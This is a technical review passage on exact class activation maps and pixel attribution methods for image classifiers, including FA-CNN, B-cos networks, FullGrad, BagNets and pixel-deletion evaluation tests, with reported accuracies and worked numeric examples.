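Computing the map in a separate branch can leave the classifier unchanged. In *Transferability of Deep Learning Algorithms for Malignancy Detection in Confocal Laser Endomicroscopy*, Aubreville, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) used such a branch in a network for detecting cancer in microscope images of living tissue from the mouth and vocal cords. The network consists of the early layers of Inception V3, followed by pooling, a linear layer and a softmax. After training, they added a second branch just before the pooling. It applies the same linear weights and then a softmax to every grid cell, which gives a 17×17 map.

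Up to the softmax, the second branch is a class-evidence layer with copied weights. Applying the softmax in each cell breaks the equality, because the average of the cells' probabilities is generally not the probability given by the average logit. Suppose the logit for cancer is 6 higher than the logit for healthy tissue in one cell and 1 lower in three others. The average difference is 0.75, so the network gives cancer a probability of 68%. The probabilities in the four cells are 99.8%, 27%, 27% and 27%, which average to 45%, so a viewer who averages the map would expect the opposite diagnosis. Showing the values from before the softmax avoids this.

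The microscope's field of view is round, so the pooling averages only the cells inside a circle. The check must use the same cells, because the mean over the whole square grid would differ from the logit even without the softmax.

Aubreville and colleagues compared their network with an older method that classifies small patches and combines the results. They tested each patient with a network trained on the others:

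| Training and test images | Whole-image network | Patch method |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth (12 patients) | 91.63% | 88.34% |
| Vocal cords (5 patients) | 89.97% | 91.39% |
| Both | 92.63% | 90.81% |

The whole-image network did worse than the patch method when trained on one site and tested on the other. For example, when trained on vocal cord images and tested on mouth images, it scored 61.68%, against 68.53% for the patch method. Adding the second branch does not change the classifier's predictions, so none of these figures reflects an effect of the map on performance.

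### FA-CNN and heads without weights

*Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) removes the last linear layer, including its bias, and assigns one feature-map channel to each class. The channel's average is the class score, so the channel itself is an exact map for that class. The design needs at least as many channels as classes.

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, give each class several channels. Their Feature-Align CNN, or FA-CNN, assigns the first $R$ channels to the first class, the next $R$ to the second, and so on. A class's score is the average over all cells of all its channels:

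$$s_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\in c}A_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The inner average is an exact map, and Farvardin and Chapman prove that Grad-CAM gives the same map. The channels come out of a ReLU and the weights are all $1/R$, so the map can only contain positive evidence.

FA-CNN's scores are never negative, so it also replaces the softmax with division by the sum of all scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. Adding 1 to each score changes the shares to 43%, 29% and 29%. A softmax would return the same probabilities after such a shift, which is why its maps are undetermined.

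The other new part is a dampened skip connection. At layer $L$, the network keeps a fraction $1-1/L$ of the previous features and adds at most $1/L$ of new ones, so the features change gradually with depth. This makes the maps at earlier layers easier to follow, but the final map would be exact even without it.

Farvardin and Chapman trained networks with the same layers and different heads on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on 100 ImageNet classes:

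| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN, averaging head | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| Same layers and skip connections, but a linear head | 93.80% | 75.32% | 77.50% |
| Ordinary skip connections, linear head | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| ResNet-18, same simple training | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.89% | 77.31% | 83.44% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 94.49% | 78.10% | 82.96% |

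The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of removing the linear layer. Accuracy fell by 0.67 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.71 and 4.28 points on the other two datasets. The simple training used neither momentum nor weight decay, which usually help. The 4.28-point gain may shrink with better training, since standard training alone raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-100.

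Farvardin and Chapman also tested the maps by removing pixels. They say they removed the most important pixels first, but they treat high remaining accuracy as a good result, which only makes sense if the least important pixels were removed first. RISE and K-Occlusion, two slower methods that run the network many times on partly hidden images, did better than FA-CNN when up to 20% of the pixels were missing. The methods were similar between 40% and 60%, and above that FA-CNN did better than K-Occlusion. Farvardin and Chapman suspect that RISE and K-Occlusion benefited from marking evidence against a class, which FA-CNN's maps cannot show.

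### What each removal costs

Zhou and colleagues lost about three percentage points of accuracy when they replaced GoogLeNet's later layers with a simpler end, but that change also removed convolutional layers. The newer experiments give a milder picture, although none of them changes a single part and nothing else:

| What the experiment removed | Network | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
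|---|---|---|
| Linear layer after the pooling, along with the softmax | FA-CNN | −0.7, +1.7 and +4.3 |
| Extra layer and final bias | ResNet-18-CAM | +3.5 |
| VGG's fully connected layers, in favour of layers that act on each cell | SoftCAM, no penalty | +0.8, 0.0 and +0.5 |
| Position of the averaging only (no removal) | SoftCAM on ResNet-50, no penalty | 0.0, 0.0 and −1.1 |

The coronavirus scan network in *Explainable AI for COVID-19 CT Classifiers* (Ye, Xia and Yang, 2021) cannot be added to this list. It has a class-evidence layer and reached 89.23% accuracy, compared with 53.72% for a ResNet-50, but it also combines evidence from all slices of a scan, while the ResNet-50 learned from single slices.

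Several studies go further and remove the biases from every layer. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 have only marginally lower top-5 accuracy on ImageNet without biases. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) argues that image classifiers don't need biases. Without them, multiplying all pixel values by a positive number multiplies all logits by the same number, so a change in contrast never changes the predicted class. A completely black image gets a logit of zero for every class. *Attribution Mask* (2021) also removes the means in batch normalisation, since they act as biases.

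Removing the biases without retraining is riskier. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) set them to zero in a collection of ImageNet networks, and the networks that lost accuracy all used batch normalisation. The paper also retrained a ResNet-50 without biases. For a picture of a gazelle, the contributions at each layer of the retrained network added up to its output of 20.2, while in the original network the sums were far from the output of 18.3. But the best heatmaps extracted from the network did not improve.

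An exact class activation map requires much less than this, since biases before the last feature tensor do not affect the equality. A search found no study that reports accuracy with and without each of the final bias, the last batch normalisation and the last ReLU. Such a study would need eight networks, one for each combination, and several training runs of each. In SoftCAM's X-ray result, two ResNets with equivalent heads differed by 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that the repeated runs are necessary.

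## From an exact map to a heatmap on the image

For a ResNet, an exact map is a 7×7 grid of 49 signed numbers whose mean is the logit. People who look at heatmaps rarely see these numbers, because the plotting program usually sets the negative values to zero, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. After these steps, the picture no longer accounts for the logit. Even without them, the map would be exact only for the grid cells, not for the individual pixels underneath.

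### From the grid to the screen

The running example has the map 8, 0, −2, −2 and a logit of 1:

| Step | Map | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact map | 8, 0, −2, −2 | 1 |
| Set negative values to zero | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Divide by the maximum | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Clipping, or setting negative values to zero, removes the evidence against the class. It raises the mean by the total size of the negative values divided by the number of cells, here 4/4 = 1. A map of 8, 0, −10, −10 has a logit of −3, but after clipping, it and the first map are identical. Clipping is so common that *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) includes it in its general formula for class activation maps, though the formula of Zhou and colleagues does not.

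Rescaling removes the overall size of the values. A map of 0.08, 0, −0.02, −0.02 has a logit of 0.01, but it also ends up as 1, 0, 0, 0. Instead of clipping, some programs subtract the minimum and divide by the range. The running example then becomes 1, 0.2, 0, 0, so the neutral cell looks like weak evidence for the class and the evidence against it looks neutral. This kind of rescaling also exaggerates tiny differences. In a map of 1.01, 1, 1, 1, all four cells contribute almost equally, but the picture shows a single bright cell.

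Enlarging a 7×7 grid to 224×224 pixels turns 49 numbers into 50,176, or 1,024 for each cell. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. It uses only the grid values, not the photograph, even though the smooth contours it produces may seem to follow an ear or the edge of a tumour.

The result also depends on whether the program sets negative values to zero before or after interpolating. Halfway between cells of 8 and −2, the value is 4 if it clips first and 3 if it interpolates first. Interpolation can also change the mean. One convention places the values of the outermost cells at the edges of the image, which gives them less weight. A row of 10, 0, 0 enlarged to five values becomes 10, 5, 0, 0, 0, and its mean falls from 3.3 to 3. Treating each cell as a square patch with its value at the centre preserves the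 mean when the map is enlarged by a whole-number factor.

### What to show instead

A better display keeps the signs and uses a colour scale with a neutral colour at zero. Maps that readers might compare, whether for different classes or different images, should share the same colour limits so that weak maps look pale. If the layout of a weak map matters, a second picture with its own labelled scale can show it.

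Drawing each cell as a plain square shows the map's real resolution. Dividing the entries by the number of cells gives 2, 0, −0.5, −0.5, the amounts the logit would lose if each cell's features were set to zero one cell at a time. The logit and any constant should appear next to the picture. For the cat in the earlier example, the caption could read "logit 1.5 = map 0.5 + bias 1". To compare two classes, the program should subtract one signed map from the other before any other processing.

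### What one cell draws on

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can affect its value. Each layer widens it by one less than the filter's width, times the distance in pixels between neighboring cells in the layer's input. In PyTorch's version of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the first convolution, 35 after the first group of blocks, and 91, 267 and 427 after the next three groups. The image is only 224 pixels wide, so 36 of the 49 cells in the final grid can be affected by every pixel, and the other 13 by all but a strip ten pixels wide along one or two sides.

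Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field usually affect the cell most, because more paths through the filters connect them to it. This makes heatmaps a rough guide to location. But an entry of 8 in the top left cell means the features there raised the score, and those features may partly reflect something elsewhere in the photograph.

Padding adds signals that are not in the photograph. Suppose a filter with the weights −1, 0, 1 moves along a row of identical pixels with the value 1. Inside the row, it returns −1 + 1 = 0. At the left end, one neighbour is a padded zero, so the filter returns 1, as if it had found a vertical edge. Later layers carry such signals inwards. Since the receptive field of a ResNet-50 is wider than the image, every cell in the final grid takes in some padding. Running an image of a single colour through the network shows what pattern the padding and the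 biases can produce without any object.

No useful classifier can have a pixel map that is exact in the same sense as a cell map. Each entry would have to depend only on its own pixel, so the logit would be a sum of separate functions of each pixel. Such a network could not respond to an edge, because an edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels. At most, the entries of a pixel map can add up to the correct total, a property called completeness.

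### BagNets and their small patches

A network can also keep its receptive fields small. BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, are ResNets in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 ones. In one version, each cell of the final grid depends on a patch of 33×33 pixels. The network scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so the class activation map is exact and each entry depends only on a small, known part of the photograph. The patches overlap, so the map still cannot show how much of an entry comes from each pixel.

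However, BagNets lose most information about how distant parts of an image fit together. Rearranging the patches leaves the score unchanged, apart from effects at the borders and overlaps. A BagNet can recognise fur or an eye but cannot detect whether the eye is in the right place on the head. It also classifies ImageNet images less accurately than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Sparse BagNets for medical images add a class-evidence layer and a lasso penalty on its maps. SoftCAM uses the same combination with ordinary networks. Sparse BagNets suit diseases with small, local signs, such as the lesions of diabetic retinopathy. An enlarged heart is harder for them to recognise, because that requires comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, and no small patch contains both.

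### Carrying the total to the pixels

Qiu and colleagues trace the coarse map back towards the image with layer-wise relevance propagation, mostly using a rule that counts only positive weights. The map's total stays the same until the last step, which clips negative values. The finer detail reflects this rule as well as the network, because the rule gives an input no share of any value it lowered.

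They tested the method on a VGG-16 by keeping the top-ranked half of the pixels in each of 2,000 images and blurring the rest. At an early pooling layer, the average drop in confidence was 19.65% with their method and 83.80% with Grad-CAM. However, they applied Grad-CAM directly to the early layer, where it works badly, so the comparison does not show that their method is better than enlarging the final map.

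Three other approaches rely on an identity that covers the whole network. Here $x_i$ is an input value and $b_j$ a bias:

| Approach | Identity for the logit | Change in ImageNet accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | $\sum_i x_i\,\partial s_c/\partial x_i+\sum_j b_j\,\partial s_c/\partial b_j$ | None, since the network stays the same |
| No biases | $\sum_i x_i\,\partial s_c/\partial x_i$ | Top-5: −0.67 for AlexNet, −0.19 for VGG16, −1.44 for a ResNet-50 variant |
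| B-cos | $\sum_i W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$ | Top-1: +0.6 for VGG-11, −1.6 for ResNet-34, −1.1 for DenseNet-121, −1.9 for Inception v3 |

**FullGrad** works on any trained ReLU network and counts every bias as a separate contribution, including batch normalisation offsets. A convolution's bias acts at every position, so its contributions form a grid that a program can display. The heatmap does not preserve the sum in the table, because *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* takes the absolute values of each channel's grid, rescales them to between 0 and 1, enlarges the result and adds up all the grids. A contribution of −2 therefore counts as positive, and a channel that hardly affected the logit can be as bright as one that determined it.

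The paper calls this heatmap approximate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists FullGrad as exactly complete, which is true of the decomposition but not of the heatmap. Signs matter for some uses. A version of FullGrad that kept the signs did much better than the standard one when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, but it did worse in the usual pixel-removal tests.

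**Networks without biases** need only the first sum, gradient times input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* checked this by comparing gradient times input with integrated gradients, a slower method. The two methods differed by an average of 93.8% for a ResNet-50 with biases and 0.0% for one without.

The ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 92.56% to 91.12%, so it made about a fifth more errors. The zero point is also a convention. Programs usually subtract the average colour of the training images first, so a pixel of exactly that colour has the value zero and gets no credit, even if it belongs to the object.

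Even in a complete map, a pixel's contribution can differ from how much the output falls when that pixel is removed. Suppose a network without biases computes ReLU$(x_1-x_2)$ for the inputs 3 and 1. The output is 2 and the contributions are 3 and −1. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the ReLU turns the resulting −1 into 0.

**B-cos networks**, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced, replace the ordinary weighted sum with one that also depends on the angle between the weights and the input. With $\hat w$ for the weights rescaled to length 1, each unit computes

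$$\big(|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w\big)\cdot x$$

For a given image, the bracket is a fixed list of weights. Chaining the layers therefore gives one list of weights for the whole network, $W_c(x)$, and multiplying it by the pixels gives the logit. The network has no batch normalisation, ReLU or max pooling. When $B$ is greater than 1, a unit reaches its highest output only if its weights point in the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

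The maps need this alignment to be readable, but not to be complete. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but the resulting weights generally lack this interpretation. More alignment somewhat reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Böhle and colleagues measured 93.8% with $B$ = 1.25 and 92.4% with $B$ = 2.5, while the maps located objects better at the higher setting. The networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

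The entries of a B-cos map depend on one another as well. For example, a unit with $B$ = 2, weights 1 and 0, and inputs 3 and 4 has a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The map assigns all of this output to the first input. But setting the second input to zero raises the output to 3, because the input vector then points in the same direction as the weight vector and the cosine becomes 1.

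The usual heatmap also omits two parts of the prediction. Training adds a constant bias to the logit before the sigmoid, and a map of the logit does not include it. The coloured pictures show only pixels with positive contributions. *SIC* (2025), which combines B-cos with comparisons to example images, leaves out negative contributions on the grounds that they cannot raise the probability. But they can lower it, so an account of the whole score should include them.

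### B-cos since 2025

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the design to image generators and stresses that the linear summary is complete only because no explicit or hidden bias remains.

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found a grid pattern in B-cos maps of chest X-rays. They traced it to convolutions that move two cells at a time and so sample the features too coarsely. The pattern accurately reflects the network's calculation, so smoothing the map would hide it without removing its cause. They instead changed the network to filter out fine detail before each reduction in resolution.

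On a pneumonia dataset, the overlap between the ResNet-50's maps and the doctors' boxes rose from 4.7% to about 10%, which is still low. The share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell slightly, from 24.1% to between 20% and 21%. Accuracy was 83.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 80.5% for the B-cos version and 79% to 80% with the filters.

With a ConvNeXt, the share of pneumonia cases detected rose from about 45% to 80%, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The B-cos networks therefore also raised more false alarms. A different decision threshold could explain part of this shift, but not all of it, because the AUROC also rose, from 82% to 88%. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it, and it does not depend on the threshold.

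### Smooth maps and sharp networks

Pixel maps of ordinary ReLU networks tend to look grainy, while enlarged class activation maps look smooth. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the grain partly reflects how ReLU networks behave, since they can react sharply to small changes, sometimes in a single pixel. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by explaining a simpler substitute for the network.

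An exact class activation map perfectly describes the part of the network after the final grid, but that part is only a substitute for the whole network. The map is smooth because the grid is coarse, not because the network ignores fine detail. A texture a few pixels wide could account for a cell's entire entry.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure graininess by the "expected frequency", which is high when a map changes rapidly from pixel to pixel:

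$$\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the strength of the pattern repeating at frequency $\omega$. Their "explanation gap" is the difference in expected frequency between the original network's explanation and the substitute's. To test whether the network itself causes the grain, they trained networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU. On three datasets of small images, smoother functions gave maps with a lower expected frequency.

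The gap does not measure whether a map highlights the right place or whether the total is right. Shifting a pattern sideways barely changes the strengths of its frequencies, so a map can have a small gap and still highlight the wrong object.

### Why deletion tests can disagree with an exact map

Deletion tests remove the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's confidence falls. Insertion tests start with an empty or blurred image and add those pixels first. Exact maps can do badly in these tests, as SoftCAM's did when Berens removed patches from fundus images.

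One reason is that the test changes the photograph, while the map describes the final features. In the running example, setting the top left cell's features to zero lowers the logit by 2. If someone instead blacks out the patch of the photograph under that cell, the cell's entry might fall only from 8 to 2, because it also depends on pixels outside the patch. The border of the black square might also look like an edge and raise the next cell's entry from 0 to 4. The new map would then be 2, 4, −2, −2, and the logit would fall by only 0.5. Both results are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing the cell's features and the second measures the effect of changing the pixels.

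Photographs with black squares are also unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the squares themselves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* found that on a VGG-16, removing the pixels chosen by several methods changed the output about as much as removing random pixels did. Random removal scatters black dots over the whole image, and the dots themselves disrupt the network's output. The paper therefore removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and treated the smallest change in output as the best result. Another remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images, but the test then evaluates a different network, which may rely on cues that the original did not use.

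The tests also use only the ranking of the pixels. A map of 10, 5, 1, 1 ranks the cells in the same order as 8, 0, −2, −2 and would get the same score, although its mean is 4.25 instead of 1. The tests usually record the class probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes.

### Optimising the test itself

If maps are judged by these curves, a network can be trained directly to produce maps that score well on them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with a method called Ra-NEM. A second network takes the classifier's internal features as input and gives every pixel a rank. During training, the program picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. The classifier stays fixed while the second network learns to rank the pixels so that the probability of the original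 class remains high.

They scored each method by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM reached 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. On VGG16, however, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues attribute this to Ra-NEM predicting each map instead of testing many altered versions of the image.

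The scores depend heavily on how the test removes pixels. For a ConvNeXt, they were:

| Removed pixels become | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurred | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank the same in every row, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with black pixels to 0.063 with blur. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows the removal method. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that the order of removal matters too.

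Ra-NEM's values rank the pixels but do not measure how much each one contributed, so they cannot add up to the logit. The ranking can be optimal for every $k$ only if the best set of $k$ pixels is always part of the best set of $k+1$, a condition called monotonicity. Møller and colleagues call this condition arguably unrealistic for many real models. Suppose patch A alone gives a probability of 0.4, and B or C alone gives 0.1, but B and C together give 0.9, more than any other pair. The best single patch is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is optimal for both $k=1$ and $k=2$.

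For the final grid of a network with GAP and one linear layer, monotonicity always holds for the logit. The cells do not interact, so the best $k$ cells to keep are the $k$ with the highest entries in the class activation map. If a test sets the features of whole cells to zero and records the logit, no ranking can beat the exact map. This test measures only the cells' contributions to the logit, which the map gives, while a test that alters pixels also measures how the layers before the grid react to a damaged image.
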